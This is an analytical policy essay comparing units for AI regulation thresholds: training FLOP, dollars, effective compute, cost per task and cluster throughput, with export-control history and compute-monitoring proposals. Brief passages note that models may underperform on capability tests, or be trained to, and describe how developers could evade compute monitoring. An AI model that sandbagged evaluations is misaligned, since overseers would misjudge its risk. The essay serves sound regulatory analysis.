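**Leaked tasks.** A system that has seen a task's solution during training can complete it quickly and cheaply without being able to do similar work, so it would look more dangerous than it is. An agency could prevent this by keeping its tasks secret and replacing them often, but then developers could not test their own systems in advance. Publishing a few examples of each kind of task would be a reasonable compromise.

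A measured cost is only the lowest that testers have managed, and someone who later finds a better approach could complete the same task for much less. The testers' prompts may be poor, the developer may have trained the model to do badly on such tests, or the model may perform below its ability without having been trained to. A failed test therefore doesn't show that a system can't do the task at a given cost. Testers could get closer to the true minimum by making many attempts, adding software tools and fine-tuning the model for the task, but they couldn't be sure they had reached it, so a cost-per-task threshold is more likely to miss a capable system than a count of operations is to miss a large training run.

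### When an old model becomes cheap

Suppose a newly released model needs $3,000 of computation to complete a listed task, and operations per dollar grow 35% a year, as in the SB 1047 example. The task costs about $1,200 after three years and $900 after four. The cost has then fallen below the $1,000 limit, although nobody has changed the model.

A model may cross the limit years after its release because chips have become cheaper. Whether the law should then cover it depends on the purpose of the limit. If the concern is how many people can afford to cause harm, the danger has grown. But the developer may have already published the model's parameters and be unable to withdraw them. An agency could avoid late crossings by always using chip prices from the model's release date, but the limit would then be a fixed number of operations expressed in old dollars. It would be better to count the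 crossing but impose a lighter duty, such as reassessing the risk and, if the developer still runs the model on its own servers, adding safeguards.

Competition from new models would make listed tasks cheap much sooner than improvements in chips alone would. If the cost of a task falls 5- to 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1 million today would cost less than $1,000 in about three to four years. A list of economically important tasks would soon cover ordinary office software. A list of dangerous tasks would also cover more and more systems, but in that case this is the purpose of the rule.

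These rates also affect how early an agency needs to act. If the cost of a newly possible task can fall 75-fold in its first year, an agency that wants a year's warning before an attack costs $1,000 has to start monitoring the threat when the attack costs $75,000. For the most destructive tasks there is little reason to have a cost limit, because a government or wealthy group could pay far more than $75,000.

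### Whether it can apply before training

Cost per task depends on how often a model succeeds, how many tokens it writes and the price of each token, none of which is known before training. Chen and colleagues could not reliably predict the cost of a single question even for finished models, although averages over many questions vary less. Forecasting the cost of a dangerous task for a model that does not yet exist would be even harder, and Anthropic has already had difficulty predicting dangerous abilities from earlier models.

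An agency could get some of the benefit of an early test by attaching the duty to the developer. Once one of a company's systems has completed a listed task below the limit, the company would have to prepare for every later, larger training run. The company would know in advance whether the duty applied, and its next model will usually be at least as capable. A developer could also test a partly trained model at fixed points during a run and report the first success, though reinforcement learning late in training might add the ability after most of the tests are done.

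Neither approach works for a company training its first powerful model. The company would have no earlier system to test, and by the time it learned that the law covered it, most of the training would be over.

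## System-level throughput

System-level throughput is the rate at which a whole installation of chips, memory and network can do useful computation. A company training its first powerful model has no earlier system for a regulator to test, but it needs thousands of chips before it can start, so the regulator could look for those instead. The US government used a unit of this kind in its export controls long before any law counted training operations.

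### Peak and delivered speed

A chip's peak throughput is the rated speed on its data sheet. The peak of a cluster, a group of chips joined by a fast network, is the sum of its chips' rated speeds. A company's peak is the sum over every cluster it uses, including those it rents. Rented clusters matter because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A register of owners would mostly list the cloud companies that rent them this hardware. A register of locations wouldn't reliably show who uses the hardware either. The United States hosts about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of these machines remotely.

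Delivered throughput is the peak multiplied by utilisation. Slow memory often keeps utilisation down, because a chip can calculate only with numbers it has already fetched. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second, and arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a job performs for each byte. A chip's speed on a job is at most the smaller of two figures:

- peak FLOP/s
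- memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity

The network can also slow a cluster down. In a training run, chips work on separate pieces of the data and then exchange results before the next step. If they calculate for 0.8 seconds and wait 0.2 seconds for the exchange, they are busy 80% of the time. On a network half as fast, the exchange takes 0.4 seconds and they are busy 67% of the time. Training programs can avoid some of this delay by having chips calculate and exchange results at the same time.

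### Two clusters with the same peak

The think tank IFP describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100. Both chips are rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but the H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, while the H200 can read 4.8 trillion. The table shows the maximum throughput of 1,000 chips of each kind, ignoring network delays.

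| Job | 1,000 H100s, FLOP/s | 1,000 H200s, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Rated peak | 9.9 × 10^17 | 9.9 × 10^17 |
| Training, at 500 operations per byte | 9.9 × 10^17 | 9.9 × 10^17 |
| Answering 100 requests at once | 3.4 × 10^17 | 4.8 × 10^17 |
| Answering one request at a time | 3.4 × 10^15 | 4.8 × 10^15 |

To generate one token, a chip must fetch every active parameter from memory. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes, and the chip performs two operations with it for each request. Answering 100 requests together therefore takes about 100 operations per byte fetched, too few to keep either chip busy. Training processes thousands of tokens at a time, so the chips spend less time waiting for memory.

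The two clusters train equally fast, but the H200s can answer 43% more requests. A limit on peak FLOP/s treats them as equal, which is right only if the rule is meant to cover training and not inference. Less similar chips are harder to compare. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq and Cerebras build memory directly into the processor, so the usual measure of bandwidth, which describes separate memory chips, does not apply to them.

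*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that memory and network speed would make useful secondary checks but vary too much to serve as a clear legal trigger. Delivered throughput also depends on the job as well as the machine, so a legislature that wanted to limit it would have to name a standard job, much as Cole wanted economists to rate personal computers by benchmarks rather than clock speed.

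### Export controls and their unit

The United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers to rival countries because weapons designers could use them. From the early 1990s until 2006, the American rules rated computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For one processor,

theoretical performance = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bits per number ÷ 96)

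The bracket equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and two thirds for 32-bit numbers. For processors that shared a memory,

composite theoretical performance = fastest processor + 0.75 × sum of the others

Four 64-bit processors of 1,000 MTOPS each scored 3,250. Processors that did not share memory received lower weights, which depended on the speed of the links between them. Unlike a plain sum of FLOP/s, the formula partly accounted for number formats and networks.

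The limits became obsolete quickly. At the start of the 1990s, a computer needed an export licence if it exceeded 12.5 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a common PC with an Intel 486 chip. By the summer of 1993, according to *Washington Monthly*, manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce 200-MTOPS computers. A paper in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them.

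In January 1996, the government raised the limits and sorted countries into four tiers (GAO, *Export Controls*, 1998). The next table shows the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, India and Russia.

| Change announced | Limit without a licence, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
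| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, and almost sevenfold in the last 17 months.

### When ordinary machines pass the limit

The 1996 rules drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart. The study argued that controls make sense only if some important military work needs fast computers, hostile countries can do that work, and governments can control the machines. A workable limit must be above the speed of machines sold too widely to control and below the speed the military work requires. If widely sold machines become fast enough for that work, no such limit exists.

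According to GAO (1998), Goodman and colleagues concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be costly and increasingly ineffective. GAO objected that the study had too little evidence that these machines were uncontrollable. Two years later, GAO could not assess the July 1999 limits because the government had justified them with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which no law or regulation defined.

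GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole control system ineffective. The rules applied to individual machines, but a buyer could link many slower, uncontrolled computers into a cluster faster than the limit. GAO also considered MTOPS an outdated measure. The Pentagon reached a similar view in February 2001, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). Limits that once applied to supercomputers now applied to low-end and midrange servers, and the Pentagon recommended controlling software instead.

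GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the January 2001 increase in the limit inadequately justified because the president's report had not addressed all the military uses that became possible at the new speed. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the justification for the next increase again focused on how easily buyers could get such computers. The government was raising the limit because it covered more and more computers, while GAO was asking what computers at the limit could do.

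This history is strong evidence that a fixed limit on machine speed becomes outdated within a few years. It is weaker evidence against using such a limit to trigger a report, because a reporting rule that covers too many clusters mainly creates paperwork, while an export ban on ordinary servers costs manufacturers sales.

### From adjusted peak performance to chip density

In April 2006, the Commerce Department replaced composite theoretical performance with adjusted peak performance. To calculate it, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed on numbers of at least 64 bits by a weight and adds up the results:

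adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion weighted operations per second. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

This formula suits simulations that need high precision, but it leaves out most of an AI chip's speed because AI developers mainly use shorter numbers. The A100 performs up to 19.5 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed.

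The AI chip controls that began in October 2022 therefore needed another measure. The current one is total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The factor of two is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition, so the result is just the rated speed in trillions of operations multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. A second measure,

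performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

is meant to stop a manufacturer from dividing a powerful chip into small ones that each stay below the limit.

The 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 billion bytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and added performance density. The strictest category now covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A second category starts at 2,400 for less dense chips.

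| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

A rule based on peak speed alone missed Nvidia's H20, a chip that is very good at inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and its total processing performance of 2,368 is just under the limit of 2,400. It has only 15% of the H100's rated speed but faster memory. By the earlier calculation, an H20 answering 30 requests at once can do about 19% more work than an H100. The US government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025. When it began to allow some sales of stronger chips to China in January 2026, it limited both total processing performance and memory bandwidth.

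### The cluster threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s

Biden's 2023 order applied the same idea to whole installations. It required reports on any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 100 billion bits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended this requirement too.

The order did not specify a number format. About 101,000 H100s can perform 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but only half as many are needed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. The worldwide total could already form more than 300 clusters that each reach 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit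 numbers.

At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. The order's thresholds for machines and models were therefore reasonably consistent for a run of about a month. But a cluster a tenth as fast could do the same work in 290 days without its owner ever having to report the cluster.

Some current proposals go well beyond reporting. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global registry that tracks advanced chips from the factory to their users, with production quotas and tamper-proof caps built into the chips. They also suggest fixed sets, in which the hardware limits how many chips can connect to each other. This limit would directly address GAO's complaint about clusters, but secure hardware for it does not yet exist.

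### Counting chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. It depends on both the number of chips and how long they run, so a cluster running for ten months counts the same as one ten times its size running for one month. Chip-hours are easier to record than FLOP because nobody has to work out utilisation. A chip that spends half of an hour waiting for memory still counts as a full chip-hour.

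Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this unit for checking how AI companies divide their computation between research and customers. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do, recording the type of chip, the hours, the user and, where relevant, the model and data. It would then:

1. convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours;
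2. sort the work into research that improves capabilities and everything else, using AI classifiers and human reviewers;
3. estimate how much capacity was idle;
4. publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers, but the company later trains on the results, so it counts toward capabilities work and brings that total to 66%. Safeguards take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. If the company agreed to slow down, capabilities work might fall to 20% and customers' share might rise to 51%.

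The hardest step is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit they have no crisp definition. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it did not classify as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. It could also cheat by using another company's chips, which would not appear in its database. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%.

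AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid some of the sorting. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used the 25% for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so.

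### Weights for unlike chips

Adding up hours on different chips requires a conversion rate, such as how many H100-hours an hour on another chip is worth. This rate is usually based on the chips' rated speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, for instance, compares 8-bit operations per second and rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion. The H200 has the same rated speed, so it counts as exactly one H100, whatever workload it runs.

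This is the problem that hedonic indexes address, because it involves valuing products that differ in several ways at once. Suppose that a new chip has four times the peak speed of an old one and 1.5 times its memory bandwidth. A regression on rental prices gives

ln(rental price) = a + 0.5 ln(peak speed) + 0.5 ln(memory bandwidth)

With these invented coefficients, the new chip rents for √(4 × 1.5), or about 2.4, times as much as the old one. Suppose a company runs 1,000 of each chip around the clock, using one type for research and the other to serve customers.

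| Basis for the weight | Old chip-hours per new chip-hour | Research share if research uses the old chips | Research share if research uses the new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 | 40% | 60% |
| Rental price | 2.4 | 29% | 71% |

If the law caps research at 30% and the company runs its research on the old chips, it complies under two of the weights and breaks the law under the third. If peak speed sets the weights, a company can move research that depends on memory, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning, to chips with fast memory and a low peak speed. The reported share of compute used for research then falls, even if researchers get as much done.

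Rental prices reflect more of what makes a chip useful, but they also rise during shortages and may include a premium for convenient software. They also can't give one weight that suits every job, since the new chip in the example may be four times as good for training but only 1.5 times as good for answering requests. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios. It would be safer for the regulator to choose the ratios, because each company would prefer ones that favor its own mix of chips.

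A regulator could avoid weights by applying the cap to each type of chip separately, so that research could take at most 30% of the hours on old chips and 30% on new ones. This resembles a matched-model index, but it would stop companies from giving each job to the chips that do it best.

### A cap on the share used for research

California may be the first state to try such a cap. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of compute that the largest developers can use for AI systems that build more capable successors. These developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving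 companies but did not name them.

The legislature has yet to consider the bill. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that developers would publish independently verified monthly accounts of how they divide their compute among research, customers and reducing risk. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit compute or require that a minimum share of it go to reducing risk, but only after making regulatory findings and reviewing less burdensome options. The office would review the limits every quarter, according to Focal News.

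A regulator can keep a 20% cap on research's share of compute without a price index or an estimate of hardware progress, which is an advantage over a dollar limit or a fixed number of operations. If every chip a company uses becomes twice as fast, its research compute and its total compute both double, so the share stays the same. This works only if all the chips improve equally. If new chips speed up research more than customer service, the share depends on the weights again.

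Better training methods don't change either part of the fraction, so a company that learns to get three times as much from each operation can make three times as much progress with the same share. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people would keep finding more efficient methods even if a company had to use all its compute to serve customers, so it would adjust the required shares according to measured capabilities.

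A constant share also lets research grow with the company. World AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. The next table assumes that a company grows at that rate, its methods become three times more efficient each year, and a cap cuts its research share from 66% to 20%.

| | Total compute | Research compute | Research compute adjusted for better methods |
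|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 100 | 66 | 66 |
| When the cap starts | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| One year later, with the cap | 330 | 66 | 198 |
| One year later, without the cap | 330 | 218 | 653 |

After a year the company has as much research compute as before the cap, but better methods let it do three times as much with that compute. Without the cap it would have 3.3 times as much compute, so at these growth rates the cap delays it by about six months. The delay might be longer, since researchers with less compute for experiments would probably improve their methods more slowly. A company could shorten the delay by building more data centres for customers, because each one would raise the amount of research it was allowed to do.

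### What inspectors can see

Large installations are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity, give off heat that infrared cameras can detect, and leave billing records if a company rents them. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network connections and power use, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. Inspectors can therefore find the machines before anyone trains a model on them. Throughput also covers inference automatically, because a chip used for inference is as visible as one used for training.

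It is much harder to tell what the machines are doing. A weather service and an AI developer can draw similar amounts of power for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring confuses the two. Classifiers that also use data on network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers tested them on cooperative users, not on companies that had disguised their work. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

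Developers can also split their work between sites. Biden's order counted only machines in the same data centre, so a company with 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s at each of two sites would have had nothing to report, although its total was above the threshold. Controls on single data centres therefore have the same weakness that GAO found in controls on single computers. Counting a company's total across all sites would catch this, but no single cloud company can calculate that total for a customer that rents from several. A regulator would have to combine records from all of them, including companies abroad, and know which customers belong to the same group.

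## The units compared under the same technical changes

A regulator who could see every cluster in the world would still have to decide which quantity to limit. Raw FLOP, training dollars, effective compute, cost per task and throughput all change in meaning as technology improves, but at different speeds and sometimes in different directions. These differences are easiest to see by applying the same technical changes to all five units.

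### Effective compute at the threshold

Let h be the number of operations a dollar buys, A the algorithmic efficiency of current training methods relative to a fixed reference method, and T the numerical threshold in the law. The table gives the effective compute of a model trained exactly at the threshold.

| Unit of T | Effective compute at the threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training FLOP | A × T | Each operation does the work of A reference operations |
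| Training dollars | A × h × T | T dollars buy h × T operations |
| Effective compute | T | The unit already includes A |
| Throughput, in FLOP/s | A × T × running time × utilisation | A slower cluster can run for longer |

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the same chain in a more general form:

performance = f_a(f_h(dollars))

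Here f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. The products in the table are the special case in which each function multiplies its input by a constant. If better methods help large runs more than small ones, A is larger for larger runs. The dollar row then understates the change, because a fixed sum pays for a larger run each year.

Of the units compared, throughput leaves the developer the most discretion over effective compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* that large training runs usually last two to four months and achieve 20% to 60% of the chips' rated speed. If A is 1, a model trained on a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s could therefore have an effective compute between 1.0 × 10^26 and 6.2 × 10^26.

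Cost per task has no row because it depends on running a model and not on training it. For a system that already exists,

cost per success = operations per success ÷ h + cost of checking

A limit on this cost covers systems below it, whereas the other thresholds cover systems above them. Cheaper chips can bring an old system below the limit, but they do not make checking cheaper. If h grows 35% a year, $2,000 of computation per success costs $813 after three years, which is below a limit of $1,000. If $400 of the $2,000 instead pays for a person to check the work, the total falls only to $1,050, and the system is still exempt.

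### Three years of progress

Suppose that h grows 35% a year and A triples each year. These rates are illustrative, but both are within the range of published estimates. After three years, h has grown 2.46-fold and A 27-fold, so effective compute has risen 27-fold at a fixed raw FLOP threshold and about 66-fold at a fixed dollar threshold.

The combined rate, about fourfold a year, is plausible. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell about 3.8-fold a year.

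The next table adds a developer that spends the same sum on training every year. It also repeats the calculation with A growing tenfold a year. The throughput figures assume constant running time and utilisation.

| Fixed threshold | Effective compute at the threshold, A tripling | Developer's size relative to the threshold, A tripling | Effective compute at the threshold, A growing tenfold | Developer's size relative to the threshold, A growing tenfold |
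|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dollars | × 66 | × 1 | × 2,460 | × 1 |
| Raw training FLOP | × 27 | × 2.5 | × 1,000 | × 2.5 |
| Throughput | × 27 | × 2.5 | × 1,000 | × 2.5 |
| Effective compute | × 1 | × 66 | × 1 | × 2,460 |

For each growth rate, the two figures in every row multiply to the same total, 66 or 2,460 apart from rounding. That total is the growth in effective compute that a developer gets from a constant budget. With a dollar threshold, all of this growth increases the capability of models at the threshold, and coverage stays the same. With an effective compute threshold, all of it widens coverage. A raw FLOP threshold splits it between the two. No unit can keep both capability at the threshold and coverage constant while h and A are growing.

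A start-up's training run might begin at a fiftieth of the threshold in each unit. If its spending stays constant for three years while algorithmic efficiency (A) triples each year, its run will still be at a fiftieth of the dollar threshold. It will have reached a twentieth of the raw FLOP threshold and exceeded the effective compute threshold by about a third.

Coverage under a dollar threshold stays constant only while spending does, and real budgets change in ways that are hard to predict. When Epoch AI forecasts the number of models above a threshold, it varies investment and the number of models between scenarios but keeps the same path for hardware price-performance in all of them.

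### How much the rates matter

At any positive growth rates, capability at the threshold rises fastest for dollars, more slowly for raw FLOP and not at all for effective compute. After three years, the gap between dollars and raw FLOP is 2.46-fold, whatever A does. The law's choice between these two matters less the faster methods improve. On a logarithmic scale, switching from dollars to raw FLOP removes 21% of the rise when A triples each year but only 12% when A grows tenfold each year.

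Throughput can move up the ranking if training runs get longer. A company that extends a three-month run to a year gets four times as many operations from the same cluster. Together with a 27-fold gain in A, this raises effective compute at the threshold 108-fold, more than under a dollar threshold. Erben and colleagues think runs longer than a year are unlikely, so this source of growth has a limit.

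Effective compute ranks first only if the agency knows A. If the agency assumes that A grows tenfold a year when it actually grows threefold, then after three years its threshold covers models with 1/37 of the intended effective compute. A raw FLOP threshold would be off by a factor of 27 in the opposite direction, so the mistaken correction is worse than none. In general, a correction gives a smaller error than no correction if the assumed yearly factor is above 1 and below the square of the true factor. When the true factor is 3, the assumed factor must be between 1 and 9, but published estimates run from 3 to 60.

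A 27-fold rise in effective compute doesn't mean that a model is 27 times as capable. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines whether the performance gap between the largest developers and those with small fixed budgets will grow, and finds that the answer depends on whether the performance measure has an upper bound. The gap shrinks on validation loss, a model's prediction error on text kept out of training, but grows forever on some unbounded measures. Many bounded measures have closely related unbounded ones.

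For example, a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a success rate only 0.9 percentage points higher than one that succeeds 99% of the time, but it fails a tenth as often, and its odds of success are about ten times as high. If the percentage matters to the public, models at a raw FLOP threshold and at a dollar threshold may soon be about equally dangerous, so the choice of unit would hardly matter. If the odds matter, the 2.46-fold gap could remain important.

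### Four single changes

The next table applies one technical change at a time and keeps developers' total budgets constant. Each cell gives a multiplier for the change in capability at the threshold, measured in effective compute, followed by a word for the change in coverage. For cost per task, the listed task fixes the capability.

| Unit | Chips twice as fast, same price | Method needs a third of the operations | 8-bit to 4-bit numbers | Spending moved from training to inference |
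|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training FLOP | × 1; more | × 3; same | × 0.8; more | × 10; fewer |
| Training dollars | × 2; same | × 3; same | × 1.6; same | × 10; fewer |
| Effective compute | × 1; more | × 1; more | × 1; more | × 10; fewer, unless the test allows long reasoning |
| Cost per task | Fixed; more, including old models | Fixed; more, if new models are cheaper to run | Fixed; more, if models still pass | Fixed; fewer, if answers become too expensive |
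| Throughput | × 1; more | × 3; same | × 0.8; more, if the law rates chips in 4 bits. × 1.6; same, if it keeps to 8 bits | About × 1; same |

If chips become twice as fast for the same price, more companies cross a raw FLOP threshold on the same budgets. A dollar threshold covers the same companies as before, but a model at the threshold has twice the effective compute.

The table assumes that developers who find a better training method keep their runs the same size and train better models. If they instead cut their runs to a third of the size, thresholds in raw FLOP or dollars cover fewer runs, while a threshold in effective compute covers as many as before. The effect on cost per task depends on how they save the operations. If they cut parameters and training data in equal proportion, each shrinks to 1/√3, or 58%, of its former size, and an equally capable model costs 42% less to run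 for the same number of tokens.

**Fewer bits.** *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 4-bit training method with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. The Nvidia chips it runs on perform two to three times as many operations per second in 4 bits as in 8. The table is based on the assumptions that 4-bit operations run twice as fast and that a 4-bit run needs 25% more operations than an 8-bit run for the same result, which makes each 4-bit operation worth 0.8 of an 8-bit one.

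The 25% is a guess, but recent experiments make it plausible. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Their best 4-bit method gave a final loss less than 1.2% and 0.81% higher, respectively, than 16-bit training.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so closing even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093 for small Transformers implies that closing gaps of 0.81% and 1.2% would take 9% and 14% more compute if training could eventually remove all of the loss. If training could remove only a third of the loss, closing them would take 29% and 46% more. A law that counts all formats equally therefore overstates a 4-bit run somewhat, but by much less than the fourfold difference in bits.

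An agency could not determine the exact weight with a short test. Agrusa and colleagues found that weaker 4-bit methods often looked better than the strongest one at first, and the ranking stabilized only well after 150 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits, so they kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits.

That mixture also complicates a count based on hardware. Where records cannot separate operations in different formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's rated speed in the smallest format. Suppose that 15% of a run's operations use 16 bits and the rest use 4 bits, at four times the speed. Multiplying the whole running time by the 4-bit speed then overstates the total by 45%, at equal utilisation. This is more than the 30% error that the European Commission allows, and a developer just below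 the threshold would appear to be above it. Counting from the model's parameters avoids this overstatement.

**More inference.** The table uses the rate Ruiloba Portilla reported, at which 25 times more inference makes up for a tenfold cut in training. In Ansari's more extreme illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in a single pass needs only 10^24 with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, making up for that hundredfold cut would take about 630 times as much inference per answer, and on many tasks the gains would level off before that point.

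This change affects throughput thresholds least because inference uses the same chips as training. But regulators can then infer less from throughput about any model trained on those chips. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a report that the ratio of training to inference compute is about 1:4. A cluster that splits its work this way performs only a fifth of the training operations that the formula in the first table implies.

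### Scores on the practical tests

A unit that keeps its meaning under all four changes could still be impossible to administer. The scores below are judgements, and "high" is always better.

| Unit | Advance knowledge | Simplicity | Outside verification | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training FLOP | High: developers plan large runs in detail | Medium: the formula is short, but synthetic data and merged models need rules | Medium: cloud records show chip-hours but not utilisation or number format | Medium: a smaller run weakens the model, but distillation and inference can make up for it |
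| Training dollars | Medium: developers know their budget but not always the official price of computation | Low: the law must say which costs count and how to price owned chips | Medium: invoices cover only rented chips | Medium: market prices prevent false internal prices, but the gaps in a FLOP count remain |
| Effective compute | Low: a developer can measure the gain only after training | Low: it needs a reference method, a scale and a test | Low: the gain depends on secret methods | Medium: better methods count, but a developer can aim for a poor test score |
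| Cost per task | Low: success rates and token use are unknown before training | Low: each task needs a pass mark, a price rule and many attempts | Medium: outsiders can test products on sale but not internal models | Medium: moving work to inference does not hide it, but a model can underperform |
| Throughput | High: the machines exist before the run | Medium: rated speeds are public, but unlike chips need weights | High: large sites, their power use and chip sales are hard to hide | Low: companies can split clusters or run smaller ones for longer |

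The two "high" scores for advance knowledge describe different amounts of warning. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows the maximum compute available to it 3 to 12 months before training, but has a high-confidence estimate of the run's total compute only in the last two weeks. Throughput therefore gives a regulator more time to prepare, but less certainty about what the developer will train.

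### Disagreements with published comparisons

In 2024, Heim and Koessler scored eleven possible metrics in a table that had no separate rows for training dollars, cost per task or throughput. They rated training compute "high" for ease of measurement, difficulty of circumvention and external verification. They rated effective compute "medium" on all three, although their text calls it difficult to measure and difficult to verify externally. They described the table as a first pass, and later evidence seems to fit the text better than the table.

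Their higher scores for raw FLOP partly reflect their decisions to count only pre-training and not to treat better methods as circumvention. Counting only pre-training avoids most of the hard accounting cases but suits current models less well. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Adding the two stages together only partly solves this, because the sum gives every operation equal weight, even though one spent on reasoning training may add more capability than one spent on pre-training.

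The later study by Erben and colleagues, including Heim, supports a lower score for verification. It recommends comparing a developer's hardware-based estimate with its parameter-based one, and gives a more than tenfold discrepancy as an example of evidence of non-compliance. But estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP differ by less than sixfold and are on opposite sides of the European threshold. The comparison also cannot detect a developer that falsifies both figures consistently. Cloud records would help, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

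Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This might catch false reports, but it would also flag honest developers with better methods. If a company secretly makes its training three times as efficient, its model will perform as if the company had used three times the compute it reported. Investigators would then have to examine the company's methods, and effective compute scores low on verification because it requires the same examination.

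*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the expert group behind SB 53, notes that outsiders may be able to reproduce the results of risk evaluations, while checking training compute may require monitoring a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler instead consider training compute easier for outsiders to check. The disagreement is largely about timing and access. Before training, there is no model to test, but a cloud company can see that a customer has reserved thousands of chips. After release, anyone with access can rerun a test, while the training total remains private.

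The California group cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many conclude that it does not. This counts against effective compute in particular, since usually only the developer knows its own gain.

The published comparisons agree more closely about dollar thresholds. The California group prefers training compute because monetary cost is hard to calibrate across developers. Erben and colleagues call a dollar threshold feasible but see "little upside", since nobody has standardised which costs to include. They use a 2024 source to put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million. The same compute would cost $22 million at the A100 price and utilisation assumed for SB 1047. This threefold difference between two reasonable conversions is larger than the effect of three years of cheaper chips in the calculation above.

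Erben and colleagues add that adjusting a dollar threshold for cheaper computation may matter less if the threshold is meant to follow the frontier rather than a fixed level of capability. The three-year calculation supports this, because a dollar threshold keeps covering the same developers as long as their budgets stay the same.

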